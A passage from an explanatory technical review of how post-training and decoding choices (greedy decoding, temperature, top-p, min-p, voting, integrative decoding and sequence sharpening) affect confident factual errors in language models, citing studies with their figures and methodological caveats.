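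These models clearly store the right answer in some form, since another prompt brings it out, but it may not be the second most probable answer when the model gets the question wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tried to retrieve the right answer by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, shifting them towards the pattern typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of those on unknown facts. The difference supports their way of sorting known facts from unknown ones, but most of the errors on known facts remained even after this direct intervention.

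### How post-training multiplies confident errors

The instruction-tuned Mistral was more confident in its errors than the base version. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is general by comparing five base models with their post-trained versions, which were trained further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. They answered 22,267 questions using greedy decoding, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, and the rest from TriviaQA.

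They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T),

and called an error confident if this was at least 0.95. For a three-token answer, that means a probability of at least 0.86 for the answer as a whole. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real factual errors and not faults in the grading.

In the table, the last two columns follow from the reported counts. They give the share of all confident answers that were wrong.

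| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

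The 10- to 35-fold increase in confident wrong answers partly reflects greater confidence overall, because confident right answers also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by a smaller factor, 3 to 10, which is still a serious loss. When highly confident, these base models were almost always right, while their post-trained versions were wrong between a tenth and a quarter of the time.

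Many of the errors look like the crowding-out described above. Qwen3-8B placed the Battle of Waterloo in France and gave Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan (it is Regina), while Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*. In the audited sample, 44% of the errors were closely related to the correct answer within the same topic, and 32% replaced an obscure correct answer with a more prominent one.

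#### The chat format and the training stages

Post-trained models normally receive questions wrapped in a chat format, which could cause overconfidence. To check this, Huang and colleagues tested three of these models without the format. Confident errors were still 13.7 times as common in Mistral-7B as in its base model, 6.0 times in Llama-3-8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3-8B. They conclude that changes to the models' weights explain most of the effect. Their counts make this doubtful for Qwen and Llama, because removing the format eliminated 59% of Qwen's confident errors and 83% of Llama's, compared with 47% of Mistral's.

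The comparison is also uneven because the base models saw two worked examples before each question, while the post-trained models without the chat format saw none. The size of the increase varies within the study too, and for Qwen3-8B in its chat format it is 35.4 times in the main comparison and 10.0 times in this one. The direction of the effect is consistent, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

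Better evidence that training matters comes from Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose makers published the model at every stage of post-training. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 852 after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Answers stayed about three tokens long, so the rise isn't due to longer answers.

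*The Alignment Paradox* offers a mathematical reason for the effect of preference training. A common method, direct preference optimization, minimises

−ln σ(βΔ),

where Δ is how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, whether or not the model has any knowledge to support the preferred answer. This explains a pressure towards overconfidence, but not how large the effect should be, and the first stage of Tülu 3's training quadrupled confident errors without using preferences at all.

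If the unlimited gap is the problem, capping it should help. In Mistral-7B, the cap did reduce confident errors, mostly by preventing damage from prolonged training. After eight passes through the preference data, the model made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35%. After a single pass, the cap reduced them by only 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591.

#### Resampling the confident errors

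Huang and colleagues found that drawing new answers seldom corrected a confident error, which suggests that such errors are not just accidents of greedy decoding. They drew ten new answers to each question at temperature 0.7. In Mistral-7B, 68.4% of the confident errors came back as the same false answer, and the correct answer appeared in about 7% of samples. At temperature 1, the false answer persisted in 44% of cases, and the correct one appeared in about 12%. Most of the answers that changed were therefore still wrong. These figures overstate the benefit of random sampling, because the test included only questions the model had answered wrongly, so sampling could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

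Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning, also fails to detect false answers that the model repeats. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

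The 0.51 probably doesn't apply to post-trained models in general, since Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.790 with chat and instruction-tuned models. *The Alignment Paradox* probably differs because it concentrates on answers that were already highly confident, which leaves little disagreement to measure. Within that group, the entropy of the model's final next-token distribution still scored 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B, so the probabilities contain some information about which answers are false even when every sample agrees.

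### What the remedies removed

Huang and colleagues then tested five remedies that don't change the model's weights. Layer contrast subtracts a prediction read from one of the model's earlier layers, and self-consistency takes a vote among several samples. The table shows their main results, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Remedy | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Layer contrast | 8.3% | 97.1% |
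| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Prompt asking the model to express uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Abstaining when entropy is high | 4.8% | 97.0% |

Layer contrast ranked first here, but it did worse in a wider test on four other models, where it removed between 2.2% and 6.2% of confident errors. Some of that was probably noise, because rerunning plain greedy decoding as a control also "removed" up to 3.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, layer contrast removed 3.4% and the control 3.2%, so the method itself achieved almost nothing. On Qwen3-8B, it removed 5.7% but lost nearly a fifth of the right answers.

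No remedy removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. Some prompts removed far more errors but also lost more right answers. When told to answer "I do not know" unless completely confident, Qwen3-8B dropped 75% of its confident errors and 35% of its confident right answers. The test set contained equal numbers of each, so the prompt removed more errors than right answers there. But the full set of questions had 5,140 confident right answers and 1,768 confident errors. At the same rates, the prompt would remove about 1,800 right answers and 1,300 errors. It would suit only someone who minds a confident error more than a missing answer.

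Putting a passage that contains the correct answer into the prompt works better, but it doesn't always work. When the researchers did this, Mistral-7B still missed roughly three in ten of the questions it had confidently answered wrong before.

### How far down the true answer ranks

The remedies might fail because the correct answer no longer ranks close behind the false one. To test this, Huang and colleagues checked the rank of the correct answer's first token in 500 confident errors from each of two post-trained models.

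| Model and question set | Median rank of correct token | Correct token ranked second | Correct token below rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 42 | 8% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16 | 11% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 20% | 6% |

The correct token usually ranked far down the list for obscure facts, but it was often among the top five or six for better-known facts, such as those in TriviaQA. Even on TriviaQA, excluding the top token and taking the second would produce the correct token in at most a fifth of these errors.

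The same rule would also bar the top token when it was right. Mistral-7B gave 1,366 confident wrong answers and 4,133 confident right ones. Even at the more favourable TriviaQA rate of 17%, barring the top token in all of these answers would fix about 230 errors and spoil around 4,000 correct answers. The replacement often isn't a sensible alternative, since 27% of the tokens Mistral-7B ranked second to fifth were punctuation or short word fragments.

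Raising the temperature does little to correct an error when the false token scores far above the correct one. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the false token's raw score exceeded the correct token's by 9.79 on average. Softmax turns differences in score into ratios of probability, so a gap of that size makes the false token e^9.79, or about 18,000, times as probable as the correct one. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, but the false token is still about 130 times as probable, and every other wrong token becomes more likely too.

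Layer contrast can do better only if the earlier layer gives the false token a larger lead over the true one than the final layer does. In the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the leading token had almost no lead until about layer 26, after which its lead quickly grew past 4 points. This happened for both right and wrong confident answers. If the earlier layer barely separates the tokens, subtracting its scores does little to reduce the false token's lead.

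### Knowledge that never reaches the output

When a model ranks a correct answer low, it may not know the answer, or it may store the answer but fail to produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, devised a way to distinguish the two cases. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs, so a score that ranks six of them properly gives a knowledge value of 0.75.

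External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of an answer or the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether an answer is right. The knowledge counts as hidden if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

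Gekhman and colleagues tested three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 and added the true answer if it wasn't among them. The probe's knowledge scores were on average 40% higher than the best external measure's. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B, largely because Llama was good at judging answers when asked whether they were true.

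One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it first. For about 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

The study also compared ways of choosing a final answer. These are averages over the three models.

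| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sampled answer with the highest total probability | 22.3% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Replacing greedy decoding with a single random draw reduced accuracy by more than a third, while choosing the most probable complete answer slightly improved it. Yet the samples included a correct answer for 44% of the questions. Random sampling produced correct answers that greedy decoding missed, but output probabilities were a poor way to identify them, and the probe was only a little better.

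*Inside-Out* and *The Alignment Paradox* agree that the true answer is often very improbable as output, but they seem to disagree about whether the model's internal activations contain it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, probes could tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.8, but detecting that "France" is a bad answer doesn't supply the right one, "Belgium". *Inside-Out* addresses this limitation by making the probe rank competing answers to the same question. Its results suggest that models store some true answers that they almost never write, at least for the four kinds of fact it tested.

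To produce such an answer, a method must not only lower the probability of "BMW" but also generate "Volvo Buses" as a candidate and identify it as correct. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the missing candidate by hand, and they had first trained the probe on other questions with labelled answers.

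## More random and less random sampling

Raising the temperature makes an improbable true answer such as "Volvo Buses" more likely to appear, but also makes improbable false answers more likely. Lowering it makes both less likely. Whether extra randomness helps depends largely on how the samples are used. A single random sample is usually less accurate than the model's top choice, but a vote among many samples can be more accurate.

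### What temperature can and cannot repair

A temperature of T changes the probability of token i from pᵢ to

pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T)).

Sampling at a temperature of T = 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 and two wrong answers have 0.1 each. The square roots are 0.894, 0.316 and 0.316, so the correct answer's probability falls to 0.894/1.527, or 0.59. If a false answer instead has 0.6 and the true one 0.4, the true answer's probability rises, but only to 0.45.

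No temperature can raise the correct answer's probability above 0.5, because flattening never changes the ranking. The gain is 5 percentage points and the loss is 21, so sampling at temperature 2 would beat plain sampling only if questions of the second kind outnumbered those of the first by more than four to one.

Greedy decoding always gets the first question right and the second wrong, so random sampling has more room to improve on it. At temperature 2, sampling beats greedy decoding if at least 48% of the questions are of the second kind. But this also requires the true answer to rank close behind the false one, and it often doesn't. In the experiment behind the "Volvo Buses" example, a single random draw was right less often than greedy decoding.

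Flattening is riskier with a real vocabulary than these small examples suggest. Suppose the false answer has probability 0.60, the true one has 0.39, and 10,000 irrelevant tokens split the remaining 0.01 equally. Plain sampling picks an irrelevant token in 1% of draws. That rises to 45% at temperature 1.5 and 88% at temperature 2. At temperature 2, the true answer's probability falls from 39% to 5%, even though it has risen relative to the false answer's.

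### Greedy decoding against top-p in free text

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy decoding with top-p sampling at p = 0.9. The models had between 126 million and 530 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text, so the results are a poor guide to current chatbots. The paper's test, FactualityPrompts, is still in use. In it, the model continues 16,000 opening sentences, half of them true and half false.

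A program checks the continuations against Wikipedia in two ways. The named-entity error is the share of named entities, such as people and places, that don't appear in the relevant article. The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that a separate classifier labels as following from sentences in the article. The table shows results for continuations of true opening sentences.

| Parameters | Entity error, greedy | Entity error, top-p | Entailed, greedy | Entailed, top-p | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, top-p |
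|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% | 59.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 12.9% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 22.8% | 7.1% | 19.4% | 0.1% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 11.8% | 15.9% | 0.1% |

At every model size, greedy decoding had an entity error 12 to 15 points lower than top-p sampling with p = 0.9. Top-p sampling excludes the least probable tokens, so plain sampling would presumably have done even worse.

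The repetition columns complicate this comparison, because some of greedy decoding's advantage per claim may come from making fewer claims. In one example, the largest model followed a sentence about lung cancer with an estimate from the American Cancer Society, then repeated the same sentence until it reached its length limit. That text has a low error rate because it makes only one claim.

The absolute rates should also be read with caution, since a name can be missing from the article and still be correct. Lee and colleagues compared their measures with human fact-checks of 200 continuations. The measures correlated strongly with one researcher's judgements (0.81 for entailment and −0.77 for entity error), but the correlations were about half as large after they pooled these judgements with those of two paid annotators.

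Greedy decoding still produced many errors. After the false opening "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", the model's output recommended too much red meat, sugar and fat. Another output attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks. Greedy decoding already picks the model's most probable token at each step, so reducing randomness can't remove these errors.

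### Limiting randomness to where it does less harm

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more damage late in a sentence. Almost any opening is harmless, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is" few continuations are true. Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore shrinks the nucleus as each sentence proceeds. For the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1)),

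where p is the starting threshold, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.59 for the fifth. It reaches the floor at the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 after a full stop.

The table shows the results of adding these parts one at a time for the model with 1.3 billion parameters. Diversity is the proportion of distinct four-token sequences across ten continuations of the same prompt.

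| Rule | Entity error | Entailed | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Decay only | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |

With a floor of 0.3, the full factual-nucleus rule closes about four-fifths of the gap in entity errors between top-p and greedy decoding, and it produces far less repetition than greedy decoding. A smaller fixed p would also reduce errors, but factual-nucleus sampling makes fewer errors at the same level of diversity. This means that accuracy depends on where the randomness is applied as well as how much there is.

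Even so, the rule mostly trades some of greedy decoding's accuracy for better prose. Training had a larger effect than any of these settings. Lee and colleagues trained the same model further on Wikipedia, adding the article's title to each sentence and concentrating the training on the second half of each sentence. This reduced the entity error under factual-nucleus sampling from 42.1% to 23.6%.

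Position in the sentence is only a rough guide to risk. "In 1876, Bell patented the telephone" states its date near the start, where the rule allows the most randomness. A better rule would detect when the next token needs to be specific, but the model's entropy can't show this. The distribution may be flat because many continuations are acceptable, or because only one name is right and the model hasn't learned it.

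Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL Sampling*, separate the two cases by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models in the same family usually have lower entropy. If the entropy drops steeply with size, a better model would know the answer, and the smaller model's uncertainty is ignorance. If it stays level, the text could really continue in many ways. Extending the curve to an infinitely large model gives an estimate of the uncertainty that no amount of knowledge would remove. The model's entropy in excess of this is its residual entropy, which sets the nucleus:

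p = exp(−residual entropy / T).

T controls overall randomness and is separate from the sampling temperature. Suppose the model's entropy is 2 both after "The screenwriter of the film is" and at the start of a new sentence. If the curves level off at 0.4 for the screenwriter and 1.9 for the new sentence, the residual entropies are 1.6 and 0.1. With T = 2, the rule samples from the top 45% of the probability for the screenwriter and the top 95% for the new sentence.

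Running a family of models for every token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained a small model, with 70 million parameters, to predict the curve from the preceding text. This added 11% to generation time. They tested the method on FactualityPrompts with Pythia 6.9B, an open base model. It produced more factual text than top-p at the same diversity, and more diverse text at the same factuality. Both can improve together because the method reduces randomness at names and increases it where many continuations are true. The small model also improved the output of two other model families without retraining.

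When Chang and colleagues removed the estimate of unavoidable uncertainty, so that the rule narrowed the choice wherever predicted entropy was high, results got worse, which supports their explanation. On 100 prompts, human judges preferred the new method for factuality in 26% of comparisons with top-p and preferred top-p in 20.5%, with the rest tied, but the difference was not significant. It became significant, at 35.5% against 21.5%, only when the method also subtracted a weaker model's predictions.

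Chang and colleagues also prove that with T = 1 the rule excludes every false token if the residual entropy is exact and the model's top-ranked tokens are true. Because of the second condition, the proof doesn't cover confident errors. If the model ranks a false name first, every nucleus contains that name, and narrowing the nucleus makes the model more likely to choose it.

### Temperature tests on newer models

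In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) report that factual accuracy falls steadily as temperature rises. They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini, on three question sets without giving the models documents to consult. The smaller Llama models in some cases lost more than 60% of their accuracy as the temperature rose to 2, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less.

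However, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy had almost no room to rise. The resampling test in the previous section had the opposite bias, because it included only confident errors. Neither test measures the net effect over all questions. Fastowski and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 study by Renze and Guven, which found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1.6 had no significant effect on problem-solving.

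A better-designed test of factual knowledge also found no effect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on all 1,094 of its questions, using four recent open models and holding everything else fixed. The share of answers with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 points, and no change was statistically significant. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the share was 15.8% at temperature 0 and 16.0% at temperature 1, which left plenty of room for improvement.

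These results are easier to reconcile if post-trained models have sharper distributions than base models, as the growth in confident answers suggests. If the top answer has a probability of 0.98, switching from greedy decoding to plain sampling changes the output only 2% of the time. Sampling changes many more answers when the model's distribution is flatter or the temperature is well above 1.

Tests with supplied documents measure whether answers are faithful to those documents, and they mostly show small effects too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models at temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Roig generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so a program could check every answer. For documents of about 32,000 tokens, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, while the gap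 between the best and worst models was more than 70.

Temperature 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. But on questions about things the documents never mentioned, one of the three higher temperatures produced the fewest invented answers in 48 of the 90. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. The count doesn't support this, because it compares one temperature with the best of three. If the four settings differed only by noise, a higher temperature would come first about 75% of the time. The observed rate was 53%, which favours temperature 0, if anything.

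Roig's evidence on endless repetition is stronger. With documents of 128,000 tokens or more, models at temperature 0 were more likely to get stuck in a loop and never finish their answer, in one case 48 times as often as at temperature 1. A looping answer is useless even if every statement in it is true, so a little randomness can help without improving the model's factual knowledge.

Two narrower studies suggest that weaker models are the exception. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that similarity to the reference answers changed little from temperature 0 to 1 for most models, but Falcon-7B's score on one set of questions fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Similarity is only a proxy for accuracy. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

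### Min-p and very high temperatures

Top-p can fail at high temperatures because irrelevant tokens take up so much of the probability. In the earlier example with 10,000 irrelevant tokens, applying top-p at 0.9 after a temperature of 2 still leaves them with 86% of the probability, because the distribution is very flat and top-p keeps adding tokens until it has covered 90% of it. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) found this kind of failure on reasoning tests, where top-p's accuracy dropped by up to 74% at temperature 2.

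Min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* introduced, sets the cut-off relative to the top token instead. It keeps token i only if

pᵢ ≥ m × (probability of the top token),

where m is a fraction such as 0.1. If the top token has 0.9, the others need at least 0.09. If the top token has only 0.1, they need 0.01. In the example, min-p removes all 10,000 irrelevant tokens and returns the true answer's share to 45% at temperature 2. That still leaves it behind the false answer.

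*Turning Up the Heat* claimed that min-p gave better quality and diversity than existing methods across several tests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and found little support for this. The original analysis of human ratings had left out a third of the scores. After they restored these scores and corrected for multiple tests, min-p was significantly better in only one of 12 comparisons. They also ran the common samplers on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. When each sampler got the same amount of tuning, min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others.

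In the human ratings, min-p outperformed other methods mainly at high temperatures, where every method scored worse than it did at lower ones. Min-p therefore limits the damage from a high temperature, which helps people who want a high temperature for other reasons. Neither the human ratings nor GSM8K measures factual recall, so this evidence is no reason to expect min-p to improve factual accuracy.

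At temperature 1, the choice of cut-off has no consistent effect. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), adding top-p to plain sampling on the same questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 3.3 points, lowered Mistral-7B's by 4.5 and changed Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.7. Min-p changed none of the three significantly.

### Why a vote can benefit from randomness

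Self-consistency takes the most common final answer among several samples. It needs a temperature above 0, because at 0 all the samples would be the same.

The table shows the chance that a majority vote is right when there are only two possible answers.

| Chance that one sample is right | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

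Voting over many samples favors the answer the model already gives most often, whether or not it is right. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. If it appears in 40% of samples and six wrong answers appear in 10% each, a vote over many samples will almost always pick it.

Voting changes how much a high temperature harms accuracy. In the first example of this section, temperature 2 reduces the right answer's share from 0.80 to 0.59, but a large vote still picks it because the two wrong answers have only 0.21 each. In the second example, temperature 2 raises the true answer's share from 0.40 to 0.45, so a single draw is right 45% of the time, but a vote of 101 draws is right only 16% of the time because the false answer is still more likely. Voting lowers accuracy whenever the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true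 one.

Self-consistency therefore steers towards probable answers even though it samples improbable text. It improves most on greedy decoding when many lines of reasoning reach the same right answer and the wrong answers vary, as often happens in maths. On short factual questions, greedy decoding usually finds the most probable answer already, and Gekhman and colleagues' vote among 1,000 samples barely improved on it. Voting also rarely corrects confident errors, because the same false answer appears in most samples.

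### Combining samples into one text

Voting works only when a program can count matching answers, and two biographies of the same person never match word for word. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses each token of a new text by a vote across the samples.

The model first writes several responses to the prompt at temperature 0.7. The program then builds one input per response, consisting of the prompt, that response, and the prompt again with an instruction to answer it once more. The model processes all these inputs in parallel, and the program picks the token with the highest sum of log-probabilities:

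next token = argmax over y of Σⱼ log P(y | prompt, response j, prompt, text so far).

The method adds the chosen token to every input and repeats the process. In Cheng and colleagues' illustration, two of four draft biographies of Harry Potter give his birthday as 31 July 1980, one gives 28 May 1980, and one gives only the year 1981. When the new text reaches "Born on", the combined prediction favours "July".

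Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a single low probability sharply reduces a token's score. Suppose three inputs give a token 0.5 and the fourth gives it 0.001, while all four give another token 0.3. The first token has the higher average, at 0.375, but its product is 0.000125, against 0.0081 for the second. The method therefore picks the second token, which no draft makes implausible. Cheng and colleagues describe the method as "somewhat like an opposite version of contrastive decoding", since it adds predictions where contrastive decoding subtracts one.

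The experiments used six post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with greedy decoding, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose by 4 to 10 points. In lists of five achievements by a computer scientist, the share of correct items rose by 1.1 points (Llama 2) to 15.4 points (Llama 3, from 26.6% to 42.0%). On long descriptions of a given subject, a score that combines the accuracy and number of facts rose by 1.6 to 8.5 points.

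Llama 3's average number of correct achievements rose from 1.28 to 2.00, and its long descriptions contained more true facts and a slightly higher proportion of true facts, so the models didn't improve by saying less. The gains grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of drafts, so asking the model to answer again can't explain all of them. GPT-4 graded most of the facts, so the scores may contain some errors. With only four drafts, the method took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

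Many of these models' wrong answers on TruthfulQA probably vary from draft to draft, which would explain the improvement there. Where every draft repeats the same popular misconception, integrative decoding cannot correct it, and the vote should reinforce it.

### Sharpening whole sequences

Another way to favour probable text is to sharpen the distribution over complete responses. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample each response x with probability proportional to P(x)^α, where α is greater than 1. They found α = 4 worked best.

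A temperature of 1/4 raises each token's probability to the same power, but gives a different result because it acts on one token at a time. In the telephone example, the most likely first token is "Thomas", but the most likely complete response is "Alexander Graham Bell".

| Method | Names Bell | Names Edison |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50% | 33% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 39% | 60% |
| Whole responses sharpened, α = 4 | 65% | 34% |

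Sampling at low temperature favours "Thomas" without accounting for the words that could follow it. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses does account for them, including the fact that the probability of "Thomas" is split between two ways of naming Edison.

Nobody can compute P(x)^α for every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics. The program writes a draft, picks a random position, and has the model rewrite everything after it. If x is the old version and x′ the new one, the program accepts the new one with probability

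min(1, [P(x′)^α × Q(x | x′)] / [P(x)^α × Q(x′ | x)]),

where Q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. More probable versions therefore tend to survive. The program extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten such attempts per block. On maths problems, this took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary writing.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The last column gives the same models' accuracy after reinforcement learning on maths problems.

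| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened responses | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
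| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH500, most of the improvement over plain sampling came from low temperature alone. This makes sense for long calculations, because if each of 600 tokens has a one in a thousand chance of being an error that ruins the solution, about 45% of solutions will contain at least one. Sharpening removes such errors, which helps a model carry out a method it can already use. It is much less clear that sharpening would help with a one-line fact. GPQA comes closest to testing knowledge, but the version tested has only 198 questions, so the 1.5-point gain over low temperature for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to three questions.

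Slow sampling is less of an obstacle now, because *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same sharpened distribution 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that sharpening usually makes voting less accurate, even though both methods favour probable answers. They compared votes among eight responses from the ordinary distribution with votes among eight from the distribution sharpened with α = 4. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and reasoning test, by as much as 18.5 points.

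This happens because sharpening increases the share of responses that are individually probable, while a vote depends on the total probability of all the responses that reach an answer. Suppose three solutions lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 0.2, and one solution, with a probability of 0.4, leads to a wrong answer. In ordinary sampling, the right answer has a 60% share and tends to win the vote. Sharpening with α = 4 raises each probability to the fourth power, which gives each correct solution a weight of 0.0016 and the wrong one 0.0256, so the right answer's share falls to 16%.

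Sharpening can make the average response across many questions more accurate while making the vote less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that right answers gained probability overall, but the most probable wrong answer often gained more. The effect of a given α also depends on the question. It barely changes a distribution whose responses are about equally probable, but it moves nearly all the probability to the most probable response when the probabilities differ widely.

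The proposed remedy ranks the responses to each question by probability and gives extra weight to those in the middle and upper ranks, with a cap so that the few most probable responses can't outweigh the moderately probable ones. This weighted voting beats ordinary voting on the same reasoning tests with the same number of samples.

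## Sampling rules that avoid the most predictable words

Temperature changes how often a model picks its most probable token, but not which token is most probable. Some other sampling rules can bar the top token, and others penalise words and phrases that the model has already used or tends to overuse. Their designers mostly wanted livelier prose and tested for that, so there is little direct evidence of how these rules affect factual accuracy. However, simple arithmetic is enough to work out when each rule would replace a true statement with a false one.

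### The likelihood trap

One motive for these rules is that people often dislike very probable text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated generated responses on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings generally rose with a response's probability but fell for the most probable responses. The paper calls this the likelihood trap. Extremely probable text tended to be repetitive or nonsensical.

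The crowdworkers judged quality, which is different from factual accuracy. In machine translation, for example, the most probable output is often an empty string, which is useless but contains no false statements.

Probable text tends to do better in experiments that measure hallucination. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared greedy decoding and beam search with plain sampling, top-k and top-p on tasks that supply the model with relevant knowledge. Greedy decoding and beam search produced less hallucination on most of the automatic measures, and the differences were statistically significant. These results concern faithfulness to the supplied knowledge, but they still give reason not to assume that dull text is false.

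### Typical sampling

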